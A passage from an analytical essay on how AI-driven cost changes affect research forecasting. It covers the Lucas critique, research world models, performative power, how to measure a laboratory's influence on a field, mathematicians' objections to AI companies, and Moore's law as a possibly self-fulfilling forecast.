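Staff are unlikely to change their plans because of one busy month. After a year at 23, they may reasonably conclude that the laboratory has a new policy and start choosing projects that suit the agents. The jump to 90 would make the new policy obvious at once, and the old judge's forecasts would no longer be safe to use.

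The test needs a period of stable policy to measure normal variation, and a laboratory whose use of AI has grown every month may not have one. The test also covers only changes in what people believe. A cost cut can reverse a ranking even if nobody's beliefs change, so the laboratory should also calculate the cost at which the ranking would reverse. In the example, A and B have equal payoffs when an experiment costs 0.8. A cut from 1 to 0.9 leaves A ahead by 41 to 36, so the old ranking holds. A cut to 0.2 is well below 0.8 and reverses it.

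### Structural models can be wrong too

Economists usually answer Lucas's critique by building models on "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and the available technology, which policy supposedly doesn't affect. But these parameters may change too. Rudebusch points out that stability tests have rejected several models built specifically to meet the critique. Heckman describes the record of structural models as mixed at best, because economic data have yielded few parameters that stay the same.

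Lubik and Surico suggest that such models may be subject to the critique if they treat the policymaker's behavior as a fixed rule without explaining it. Harrison (2014) recommends applying Leeper and Zha's test to structural models as well, because the ones central banks normally use assume that people never change their minds about which regime is in force.

The cost model of research is open to the same objection. It treats B's chance of success, the value of a success and the number of experiments as fixed, but AI could change all three. Agents may be worse than people at the kind of work B requires. If success becomes easier, each success may be worth less. And when experiments are cheap, researchers tend to run more of them. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before A matched B at a cost of 0.2 per experiment.

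| | Assumed for B | Level at which A catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 40% |
| Value of success | 150 | 100 |
| Experiments needed | 60 | 210 |

A modest drop in the agents' success rate would not change the decision, but a drop from 60% to 35% would, since B's payoff would then be only 40.5. Doubling the number of experiments would have little effect.

Another problem is that several structural models can fit the same records. Before the cost cut, B's net payoff was 30, which the cost model explains as an expected return of 90 minus 60 experiments at a cost of 1 each. If the records contain only net payoffs, an expected return of 40 minus 10 experiments would fit them equally well. After the cut, B's payoff would be 78 under the first explanation but only 38 under the second, which would leave A as the better choice. Economists call this an identification problem. Records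 that listed returns and experiments separately would solve it, but more records of net payoffs wouldn't.

Including a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a structural model will predict well. The model's practical advantage is that it splits a forecast into parts that the laboratory can check at different speeds. The cost of an experiment takes perhaps a day to measure, the agents' success rate may take months, and the value of a success may take years. A laboratory that can't wait years can still check its forecasts of the first two.

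### Evidence from research world models

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether experimental results from one research setting help predict results in another. It defines a *research world model* as a single model that predicts the outcome of a proposed experiment in any of several research environments. An environment specifies the AI system under study, its data, its computing budget and the test used to score it.

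The researchers collected 2,653 experimental records from nine environments. The experiments had taken nearly 172,000 hours on H100 chips. Some changed how a language model first learns from text, and others changed its later training or how efficiently it runs. The research world model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, received a description of the environment and the proposed change, with or without records of past experiments, and predicted the gain.

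The study measured how well the predicted ranking matched the real one on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. With records from the same environment, the average score over five environments rose from 0.51 to 0.77. With records only from other environments, the average over a different set of five rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The second improvement is less certain because, although the ranking improved in all five environments, the 95% interval included zero in two of them. The average error in the size of the predicted gains fell by only about 7%.

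Better rankings led to better choices. When the model picked three of 16 experiments, using records from other environments roughly halved its loss relative to picking the best one. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, compared with about $127 for running one typical experiment.

The results for simpler predictors are the most relevant to the Lucas critique. One of them, a plain reduced-form model, found the most similar past experiments and predicted their median gain. It usually ranked experiments better than the language model given no records when they came from a single environment, but it did worse every time in a new environment, with an average score of 0.36 against the language model's 0.63.

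For example, switching to a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had improved results in most environments. So the simple predictor forecast a gain of 0.018 in an environment called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the switch worsened its score by 0.036, about six times the normal variation between repeated runs. The language model, without any records, forecast that the score would worsen by 0.035.

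The earlier link between Muon and better results depended on a starting point that no longer existed. Lucas described this kind of failure, although in this case no person had changed their behavior. The language model's success doesn't show that it is a structural model, because it may have relied on descriptions of similar cases rather than inferring the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens when research itself changes. Every experiment in an environment started from the same fixed setup, the predictions couldn't affect the results, and nobody crowded into a promising line of work. They measured technical gains, not the long-term value of a discovery, and tested transfer only on the initial training of five small language models. In terms of the earlier formula, the study is good evidence that records can help predict whether an experiment will work in a somewhat different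 setting. It provides no evidence about how a fall in costs changes which projects are worth running or how rivals respond.

A laboratory could adapt the study's design by treating periods as environments. It would give the judge only records from before the laboratory adopted AI agents, then test the judge's forecasts on later projects. Accuracy could drop sharply even without a change as big as AI, as it did for Gong and colleagues' management judge trained on older articles.

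### Choosing a model

A structural model has more parts to estimate, so its forecasts are often noisier. Whether it is worth using depends on the size of the change. Suppose the reduced-form judge has enough records to estimate B's old payoff of 30 almost exactly, while the cost model is right on average but its forecasts for B have a standard error of 15. If the cost of an experiment falls from 1 to 0.9, the reduced-form forecast is too low by 6, but it is still better than the cost model's. If the cost falls to 0.2, the reduced-form forecast is too low by 48, and the cost model's is much better.

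The two models have the same typical error when the cost falls to 0.75. B overtakes A a little earlier, at 0.8, so the laboratory should switch models slightly before the errors are equal.

Marschak's argument suggests, as a general rule, using the simplest model that includes everything the change is likely to alter enough to affect the decision.

- If costs, methods and competition stay within the range of the records, keep the reduced-form judge and retrain it regularly.
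- If AI changes the cost of experiments or their chance of success, model that quantity separately and measure its new value before changing the ranking.
- If other laboratories can take advantage of the same change, model their response as well. If there is too little data for that, calculate how many teams would have to enter a direction to make it a bad choice, and judge whether that many are likely to come.
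- If the change has no precedent in the records, don't rely on either kind of model. Run a small randomized trial under the new conditions and start a new set of records from it.

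## Measuring how far one laboratory moves a field

To predict how outside researchers will respond to its choices, a laboratory needs to know how much it influences them. Its share of a field's papers is a poor guide, because a laboratory that publishes 2% of the papers on a subject may inspire half of the rest, while a much larger one may publish work that nobody follows up.

Regulators have a similar problem with digital platforms, where a large market share doesn't always mean power, because opening an account is usually free and many account holders are inactive. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring influence directly. They define performative power as the largest average change that a firm can cause in a population through the actions open to it:

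P = sup over *f* in F of (1/|U|) Σ_*u* E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

- U is the population, such as the viewers of a video site, and |U| is its size.
- F is the set of actions the firm could take at a given time, such as the ranking formulas it could use. The "sup" picks out the action with the largest effect.
- *z*(*u*) is the data point that describes person *u* as things stand, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what it would be if the firm took action *f*.
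- The distance, dist, measures how different the two data points are, and E averages over chance.

Suppose a site has three viewers, and each viewer's data point is the number of minutes they spend on cooking videos. Under a new ranking formula, the first would watch 30 minutes more, the second 10 minutes less and the third the same amount. Changes in either direction count, so the average change is 40/3, or about 13 minutes, even though the net increase is only about 7 minutes per viewer. If no other available formula would produce a larger average change, the site's performative power is about 13 minutes.

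Performative power is a causal quantity, because it compares what people do with what they would have done if the firm had acted differently. Estimating it doesn't require knowing the firm's goals or why people respond. Power depends on the available action with the largest effect, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound. Actions the firm has never taken also count, so a laboratory that has had little influence so far could still have a lot of power.

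### Learning and steering

A formula makes the earlier distinction between learning about the data and steering them exact. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. If φ is the current model, the performative risk of a new model θ is:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term measures learning. The bracket measures steering, as the change in the new model's loss when the data respond to it.

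In the earlier example with a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable judge forecast a 75% success rate for direction A and the optimal judge forecast 83.3%. If the data stayed the same, switching to the optimal judge would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But the success rates respond to the new forecasts, which lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The optimal judge therefore fits the existing data worse than the stable judge, and has a lower loss only because its forecasts steer the success rates.

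Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power has little to gain from steering:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

Here θ_SL is an ordinary model that the firm trains on data from any past deployment, and θ_PO is the performatively optimal model. L limits how fast the loss can change, as in the earlier bound on stable models. The proof has four steps.

1. By definition, no available model moves the data by more than P from their present state. The data from any two models are therefore at most 2P apart.
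2. When the ordinary model goes from its training data to the data it produces, its loss rises by at most 2LP.
3. On its training data, the ordinary model does at least as well as the optimal one.
4. When the optimal model goes from its own data to those training data, its loss rises by at most another 2LP.

The bound can be very loose. In the example, if the current judge is the stable one and every forecast between 0 and 1 is allowed, the judge could change each direction's success rate by up to 15 percentage points. With L equal to 1, the formula allows a gain of up to 0.6, but the actual gain is 0.0042. Low power therefore shows that steering gains little, but the gain can also be small when power is high.

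Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to goals other than accuracy. A laboratory that wants valuable results can learn which directions are promising. It can also steer outsiders toward work that makes its own results more useful, perhaps by giving away tools for direction A. If the laboratory has little power over the field, it can treat the field's response as fixed and focus on learning. It would still have to account for feedback in its own records, because it decides which of its projects get computing time, even if outsiders pay it little attention.

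### Monopoly, competition and outside options

A firm's power depends on people's alternatives. Hardt and colleagues study this in a model where a firm accepts or rejects people according to their features, and people change their features if acceptance is worth the cost. If acceptance is worth γ and the best alternative is worth β, nobody will accept a cost above γ − β. A monopolist's power is therefore at most 2K(γ − β), where K is the largest change a person can make per unit of cost. If the alternative is at least as good as the firm's service, the monopolist has no power.

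A laboratory that gives outsiders computing time is in a similar position. Suppose it offers teams time worth 10 if they work on direction A, while a university cluster offers time worth 7 with no conditions. Teams will switch to A if switching costs them less than 3. If the cluster's offer rises to 10, none will switch.

A firm has the most power when it can tailor its rule to each person, because a single rule moves some people as far as they are willing to go and leaves others where they are. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that negotiates each grant separately could move researchers further than one that publishes a single call for proposals.

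Competition reduces power. In the model, if two firms offer the same service and people choose the one whose standard is easier to meet, neither firm has any power at the symmetric equilibrium. A firm that raised its standard would lose its applicants to the other, and one that lowered it would lose money, which the model does not allow.

Firms that each have zero power in this sense can still influence people. Suppose two laboratories hire only people with five papers in direction A. If one starts asking for eight, applicants go to the other, so neither can move the field any further. Young researchers still write five papers in A because both laboratories require them.

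The model also covers many firms that each serve an equal share of the population. As their number grows, each has less power, and their models approach a performatively stable point. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopolist's power and would choose a performatively optimal point. Laboratories that all used a research judge from the same supplier could act like a single firm without any agreement, because an update to that judge would move all of them together.

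These results seem to apply fairly well to jobs and computing grants, where a researcher chooses among offers. They apply much less well to published findings, because a mathematician who has never used a company's models still loses an open problem when that company solves it, and no outside option prevents this.

Competition can also hide a group's influence. Suppose three laboratories are racing to solve the same problem and would finish within a month of each other. Each has almost no power over what outsiders work on next year, because removing it would hardly change their choice, but removing all three could change it a great deal. Anyone studying how AI companies affect a field should therefore also estimate the companies' joint power by treating them as a single actor.

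### How researchers have measured power on platforms

Hardt and colleagues show how to get a lower bound on a site's power from existing studies of where it displays its content. Suppose a site shows two items and could swap them with a small change to its scores. The site's power is at least the average effect of the swap on whether people choose the item originally on top. They call this method discrete display design.

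They apply it to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An auction score decides which advertisement goes first, so the study used a regression discontinuity to compare advertisements that barely won the top position with ones that barely lost it. Being first instead of second added 0.0048 clicks per display, or about five per thousand. Since advertisements in second position got about 23 clicks per thousand displays, this is an increase of 21%.

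Hardt and colleagues call this a substantial ability to shape what people click on, which fairly describes the relative increase. But the definition of performative power uses the absolute change, which is below half a percentage point. Anyone reporting performative power should also give the baseline, so readers can tell whether a change is large.

The method assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person does. This is reasonable for search advertisements, since people rarely discuss them.

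Researchers without access to a firm's data can sometimes run their own experiment. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the power of online search engines with a browser extension that rearranged results at random on participants' screens. The extension imitated a change to the ranking, so they could measure the effect on tens of thousands of clicks without the search company's cooperation. A similar extension could reorder a daily list of new papers for volunteers and show how position affects what they read, although it would not show whether they change their research topics as a result.

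### Applying the measure to research

To apply performative power to a laboratory, we can take the population to be the researchers in a field who work outside the laboratory. The laboratory's actions are the results, tools and models it could release and the research agendas it could announce. Each researcher's data point is their main topic over the following year, and the distance is 0 if the topic stays the same and 1 if it changes. The laboratory's power is then the largest share of these researchers whose topic it could change.

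Suppose a laboratory announces a program on a topic. A year later, 12% of researchers exposed to the announcement work mainly on that topic, compared with 4% of similar researchers who weren't. The laboratory's power over the exposed researchers is then at least 8 percentage points.

The real figure could be higher because another action might have had a larger effect. The comparison also misses changes that cancel out. If the announcement drew 10% of researchers into the topic and 2% left because they feared competition, the topic's share would rise by 8 points even though 12% had changed topic. Comparing the shares for every topic would detect some of the changes that the first comparison misses. If the announcement also drew 3% of researchers from other topics into a related one, the lower bound would rise from 8 to 11 points.

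The size of the measured change also depends on the population. If the exposed researchers are a quarter of the field and nobody else responds, an 8-point change among them is an average change of 2 points across the field.

The 8 points are an estimate, so the lower bound is uncertain too. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 11 points with 500 researchers in each group, and from about 1 to 15 with 100. Picking the largest of many estimates also tends to overestimate the effect. Suppose a laboratory with no influence compares groups of 100 after each of 20 releases, on topics that 4% of researchers work on anyway. The largest of the 20 differences would be about 5 points on average, purely by chance. The laboratory should choose which release to study before looking at the results, or repeat the measurement for the release that seemed to matter most.

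The result also depends on which outcome is measured. A researcher who keeps the same topic but spends one day a week checking a laboratory's proofs hasn't moved by this measure. The share of working time spent on each topic would change by 20 percentage points for that researcher.

### Finding researchers the laboratory did not reach

The hardest part of measuring a laboratory's influence is finding a comparable group of researchers who weren't exposed to it. An announcement from a leading laboratory reaches nearly everyone in the field within days. The few who miss it probably differ from the rest. For example, they may work in a neighboring field or pay less attention to AI, so they might have been less likely to take up the topic anyway.

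Comparing the same researchers before and after the announcement doesn't solve this, because laboratories tend to announce work on topics that are already growing. If a topic's share was rising by 3 points a year and then goes from 4% to 12% in one year, only 5 of the 8 points are above the trend. A rival's result or new funding could account for those 5 points.

Researchers also influence one another. If exposed researchers tell unexposed colleagues about the program, both groups move toward the topic and the comparison understates the effect. Crowding makes the comparison overstate it. Suppose that without the announcement, 7% of each group would have worked on the topic. With it, the share rises to 12% among the exposed and falls to 4% among the unexposed, who see others taking the easy problems. The gap is 8 points, but the exposed group's share rose by only 5 and the other's fell by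 3. If the groups are the same size, the average change, ignoring direction, is 4 points, so 8 is no longer a valid lower bound.

#### A lottery for access to AI models

Companies sometimes create a usable comparison by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a program to give academic researchers free access to its best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the first wave drew more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and that the company decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. Any later difference between the winners' and losers' topics would therefore be due to access or chance.

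If every application had asked for five seats, about 2,000 would have won. Provided all the applicants were eligible, comparing the winners' topics with those of the other 11,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.3 percentage points in the share of applicants studying a topic that 4% would otherwise study.

Lottery winners and losers can be compared for only a short time, though. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November that the company would award another 50,000 grants first come, first served, and would invite qualified people on the waitlist before applications opened. Many who lost the lottery may therefore have gained access within four months, which is probably too soon for most researchers to have changed topic. Losers could also pay for the same models or use a rival's, which reduces the measured effect, just as alternative funding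 did for ERC grants.

This lottery would measure the effect of a tool, not of an agenda. When OpenAI launched the program, it said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". But a company can move a field without meaning to. If its models help much more with some problems than with others, researchers have a reason to choose the ones where they get the most help.

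#### Grants and release dates

Regression discontinuity could provide another comparison if a laboratory scores proposals for computing grants. It would show whether the grants changed what people study, but only for people interested enough to apply.

A laboratory could also randomize its release dates. With 100 finished results on separate topics, it could publish 50 chosen at random, hold back the rest for six months, and compare how much outside work appears on the two sets of topics. With only 100 topics, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation in the amount of work per topic, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The main drawback is that outsiders could spend those six months on problems the laboratory has already solved.

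### Evidence that falls short of a measurement

Much of what companies publish about their influence on research describes use or gives examples. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% of them used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The share whose topics changed as a result could be anywhere from zero, if they would all have had the same ideas without it, to 68%, if it suggested each user's next project. Only a comparison with similar scientists who didn't use ChatGPT would narrow that range.

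In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the result "has already inspired further developments" in both fields. Papers that build on the result would be good evidence that researchers used it, but those researchers might otherwise have written other papers on closely related questions. In that case, the result changed their methods more than their topics.

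AI's share of computer science publications rose after 2017, but this is weak evidence of the Transformer's influence because there was no comparable field unexposed to it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues' study of NIH funding and patents comes closer to measuring performative power because it isolated an effect on other organizations. However, it measured how much firms patented, and measuring performative power over topics would also require knowing what the firms would have worked on otherwise.

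### The dispute over AI in mathematics

Mathematics is currently the clearest case of a field whose members say AI companies are changing it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The same week, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). One of them, Tao (2026), posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

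The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, a famous problem is useful mainly because solving it has required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discuss, simplify and teach to students. They warn that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also complain that companies rush out announcements without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly.

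The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians had already issued the Leiden Declaration in June. Harris (2026), who helped write it, describes it in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* as an effort to preserve the discipline's autonomy. Harris writes that industry publicity distorts how people see the purposes and priorities of mathematics.

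Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians began to use computers in proofs. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that rapid progress would be disruptive and said the company wanted more contact with mathematicians.

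OpenAI has since changed some of its practices. In October, it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the results. This may well help mathematicians make sense of the proofs, but they would be spending their time on problems the company chose.

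#### What the declaration is evidence of

The declaration's signatories are well placed to notice changes in their field, so their agreement is some evidence of AI companies' influence. But they don't estimate how many mathematicians have changed topic or compare mathematics with a field that AI companies left alone, and their strongest warnings are about what could happen later.

Hardt and colleagues stress that power and harm are separate questions. The medalists and Nguyen could agree on how far the companies have moved mathematics and still disagree about whether that was good. Both expect mathematicians to put a lot of work into interpreting AI proofs. Nguyen thinks it "may take a village" to interpret them and that this isn't necessarily a problem, whereas the medalists fear that the work won't get done or that it will displace something better.

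Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes leading a group in Cambridge that studies how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do the same. Now that language models can prove interesting theorems without insights from that research, the group has lost one of its main motivations. Gowers still finds the subject worthwhile, so a count of topics might show no change even though the reason for the work is different. A survey could ask mathematicians what they had planned to work on and why they changed their minds, though they may not remember their old plans accurately.

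澎湃新闻 reports that mathematicians at Caltech wrote an open letter about the unpaid and uncredited work of checking, correcting and sometimes refuting AI results. A count of topics would also miss this effect. Records of how mathematicians spend their time would show how common it is.

#### Comparing solved and unsolved problems

Researchers could use OpenAI's largest release to measure some of what this testimony describes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. The results cover 90 of the 500 major problems on a public list ranked by AI systems. A researcher could count new human work related to those 90 problems before and after the release, and compare the change with that for the other 410. If the amount of work varies equally in both groups, the comparison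 would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

The model didn't solve problems at random, so interest in the two groups may already have been changing at different rates. A problem that was ready for a solution could have been attracting people before the release. Counts from several earlier years would help reveal such trends. Records of near misses would help more, because problems the model barely failed to solve are probably similar to those it barely solved. But Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

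Mathematicians may also move from one group of problems to the other. Suppose that before the release, each problem had ten related papers a year. Afterward, the solved ones have six and the unsolved ones have 11, because some people switched from solved problems to unsolved ones. The gap between the groups is five papers, although work on each solved problem fell by only four. The company's influence also includes the extra paper on each unsolved problem, so subtracting that paper as an outside trend would give the wrong answer for both groups.

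## Deciding whether to publish a forecast: the case of Moore's law

A laboratory that can influence a field's direction has to decide whether to publish its research judge's rankings. A published ranking could help other groups prepare for the same research direction, or it could lead too many of them to pursue it. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Many people, including Gordon Moore, have called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. There is good evidence that the forecast changed what firms and researchers did, but much weaker evidence that it caused the pace of progress.

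### How an observation became a schedule

Moore was research director at the chipmaker Fairchild when he made the forecast. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) bases it on cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that too many copies have defects. In 1965, the design with the lowest cost per component had about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The trend line ran through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

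Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, which he thought could contribute at most another factor of four. Without that contribution, growth of 640-fold in 16 years is one doubling every 1.7 years, and Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. Unlike the first forecast, which extrapolated a trend, this one resembled a structural model because it identified which source of growth was running out.

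Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law was never accurate. For example, the chip behind Moore's 1975 data point stored 16,384 bits, but Moore's calculation treated it as having about 64,000 components. This is a fair criticism of the factor of 100, but it matters less for the overall rate, because going from one component to 16,384 in 16 years still requires doubling every 14 months.

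The forecast became a schedule in the 1990s. In April 1991, a US government committee held a workshop on MicroTech 2000, a plan to reach the chip technology of the early 2000s ahead of time. The following year, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, brought together about 200 people, with Moore as chair, to write a 15-year roadmap. Spencer and Seidel (2004) give both timetables in *International Technology Roadmaps*.

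| Smallest feature on the chip | MicroTech 2000 | 1992 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 microns | 1993 | 1995 |
| 0.25 microns | 1996 | 1998 |
| 0.18 microns | 1998 | 2001 |
| 0.12 microns | 2000 | 2004 |

The 1994 edition assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months and faster than Moore had forecast in 1975. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted it, but the participants couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so they kept the old trend. The number was therefore partly a default and partly a goal, although it looked like a forecast.

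Flamm (2009) recounts in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, set out in 1992 to shorten the gap between chip generations from three years to two. The 0.25-micron generation arrived a year ahead of the industry's timetable, and the 1997 roadmap adopted two-year gaps. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the American one to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

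The ITRS lasted until 2016, when the American trade group stopped funding it, as Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* reported. In February of that year, *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) reported in *Nature* that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. The engineering society IEEE launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which also covers whole computer systems. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020) adds quantum computing. One of the new roadmap's first white papers expected traditional shrinking to end by about 2024, according to Merritt's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (2017). IEEE still publishes the roadmap, most recently as a 2025 update.

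### Why firms might need a shared schedule

A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and factory equipment at about the same time. A toolmaker that is ready two years before its customers has spent its money too early, and a chipmaker whose tools are late can't use its new factory. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, describes a roadmap as setting out common targets, alternative technologies for reaching them, milestones for each technology, and a common path for research.

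Suppose that preparing on schedule earns a firm 3 if the others are ready too and loses 2 if they aren't, while waiting earns 0. If the firm puts the chance that the others will be ready at *p*, preparing is worth, on average:

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2

This is positive when *p* is above 40%. At 30% the firm would expect to lose 0.5, so it waits. If a roadmap raises its belief to 60%, it expects to gain 1 and prepares, even though the technology hasn't changed. If every firm reasons this way, either forecast, "everyone prepares" or "everyone waits", would come true.

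A small change in each supplier's reliability can greatly change the chance that all of them are ready on time. If a chipmaker needs ten suppliers, and each independently has an 89% chance of being ready on time, all ten are ready only about 30% of the time. Raising each supplier's chance to 95% raises the joint chance to about 60%. This may be why the roadmap was so detailed. The 1992 workshop had 11 technical groups, and the ones working on printing, wiring and materials had to check their plans against one another.

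In this example, a firm has no reason to lie about its plans, because it gains nothing if others prepare while it waits. Real firms sometimes have a reason to lie. A toolmaker can profit from selling machines to chipmakers who prepare too early, and a chipmaker may hope that its rivals will waste money. A public schedule is therefore more convincing when the firms behind it have already started spending.

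### Did the forecast make itself true?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes three ways in which a model can be performative, as De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, summarize them:

- Generic performativity means that people use the model.
- Effective performativity means that using it changes what they do.
- Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using it makes the world more like the model.

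A self-fulfilling forecast has to be of the third kind. The roadmaps were clearly of the first kind, and there is good evidence that they were also of the second. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, found that the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for the industry, reorganized its program to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap. SEMATECH's board also started new work in areas such as chip design and packaging after the 1992 roadmap found that the industry was investing too little in them.

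Moore's own accounts point toward the third kind. In a Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he called the law self-fulfilling "in one respect", because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. But he told Mollick (2006) that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around the 1975 forecast. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), by contrast, argues that Moore designed the law partly as a tool to outcompete other firms, and that he and his colleagues promoted it heavily because Intel, which he co-founded, depended on suppliers to keep up.

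These accounts are easier to reconcile if the law gained its influence gradually. Mollick finds that people closely identified the industry's pace with Moore's law by the mid-1980s. In that case, the forecast can't explain much of the first two decades of growth. It certainly can't explain the doublings that happened before Moore published it in 1965.

Early progress also looks smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he left out those that fell well short of what factories could produce. His co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read magazines in 1977 without that explanation. Mollick argues that the law seemed accurate partly because people kept revising it to fit the industry. A forecast that people revise to match events can look self-fulfilling even if it had no effect on them.

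The roadmaps allow a better test because they gave dates in advance. MicroTech 2000 put the 0.25-micron generation in 1996, and the 1992 roadmap put it in 1998. If it came a year ahead of the 1992 roadmap, in about 1997, then neither published date came true. Publishing the 1998 date may even have contributed to the early arrival, since a firm that expects its rivals to be ready in 1998 has a reason to aim for 1997.

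The two-year schedule adopted in 1997 is a stronger case. Flamm reports that new generations kept arriving every two years despite repeated calls to slow down and protect profits. No firm could safely slow down while its rivals were likely to keep to the schedule. This fits the coordination example, though here firms kept to the schedule out of fear of being late as well as for the benefit of being ready together. It also fits ordinary competition, in which a slow firm would have suffered even without a written schedule.

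### Other explanations for the pace

**Physical scaling.** For about three decades, engineers could make transistors smaller by following rules published in 1974, and the smaller transistors were faster and more efficient. Khan argues that this predictability made long-range forecasts possible. If so, much of the correlation between forecast and outcome would come from a shared cause.

Mollick describes demand for memory chips as almost unlimited, with many customers upgrading at each generation. Firms could therefore expect to sell a better chip whenever it was ready. Tuomi also thinks unusual economic conditions, rather than Moore's law, drove the industry's progress.

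Mollick concludes that international competition kept the chip industry on the Moore's law curve at a time when American firms alone might have fallen behind it. American firms tried ambitious new techniques for the 64K memory chip of the late 1970s and ran into delays. In earlier years, such delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips, but this time Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

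But competition and the forecast are hard to separate. Moore said in the *Scientific American* interview that the law helped Japanese firms, because once they understood the pattern in memory chips they could "multiply by four as well as any of us". If so, new competitors learned from the forecast what to aim for, and the forecast helped cause the competition.

**Research spending.** Khan found that the industry spent a much larger share of its sales on research in the 2000s than in earlier decades. Higher spending could explain why progress continued as it became more difficult. But firms may have spent more because they expected their rivals to stay on schedule, so the forecast could also have helped sustain progress by raising research spending.

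A simple comparison over time can establish little, and prices are an example. Flamm calculates how fast quality-adjusted prices fell before and after the industry sped up in the mid-1990s.

| | Annual fall, 1991–95 | Annual fall, 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40% | 62% |
| DRAM (memory chips) | 8% | 53% |
| Power transistors | 1% | 10% |

The fall in prices accelerated most for memory, where a faster schedule should matter a lot. But prices also began to fall faster for power transistors, which don't depend on the newest manufacturing methods, so something else was lowering prices across the industry. A glut can also lower prices. Flamm, who helped devise the US policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, says the acceleration clearly had causes outside the consortium.

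Nobody can observe the same industry without the forecast, and Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry that coordinated in such detail, so there is no obvious comparison group. The most plausible guess is that chips would still have improved exponentially, because the physics allowed it and demand and rivalry encouraged it, but that suppliers would more often have had their products ready at different times. The resulting delay could have been a few months per generation or a few years. Comparing when suppliers committed money to new equipment before and after each roadmap, and how that differed from suppliers to other industries, would narrow the range.

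### Where belief stopped working

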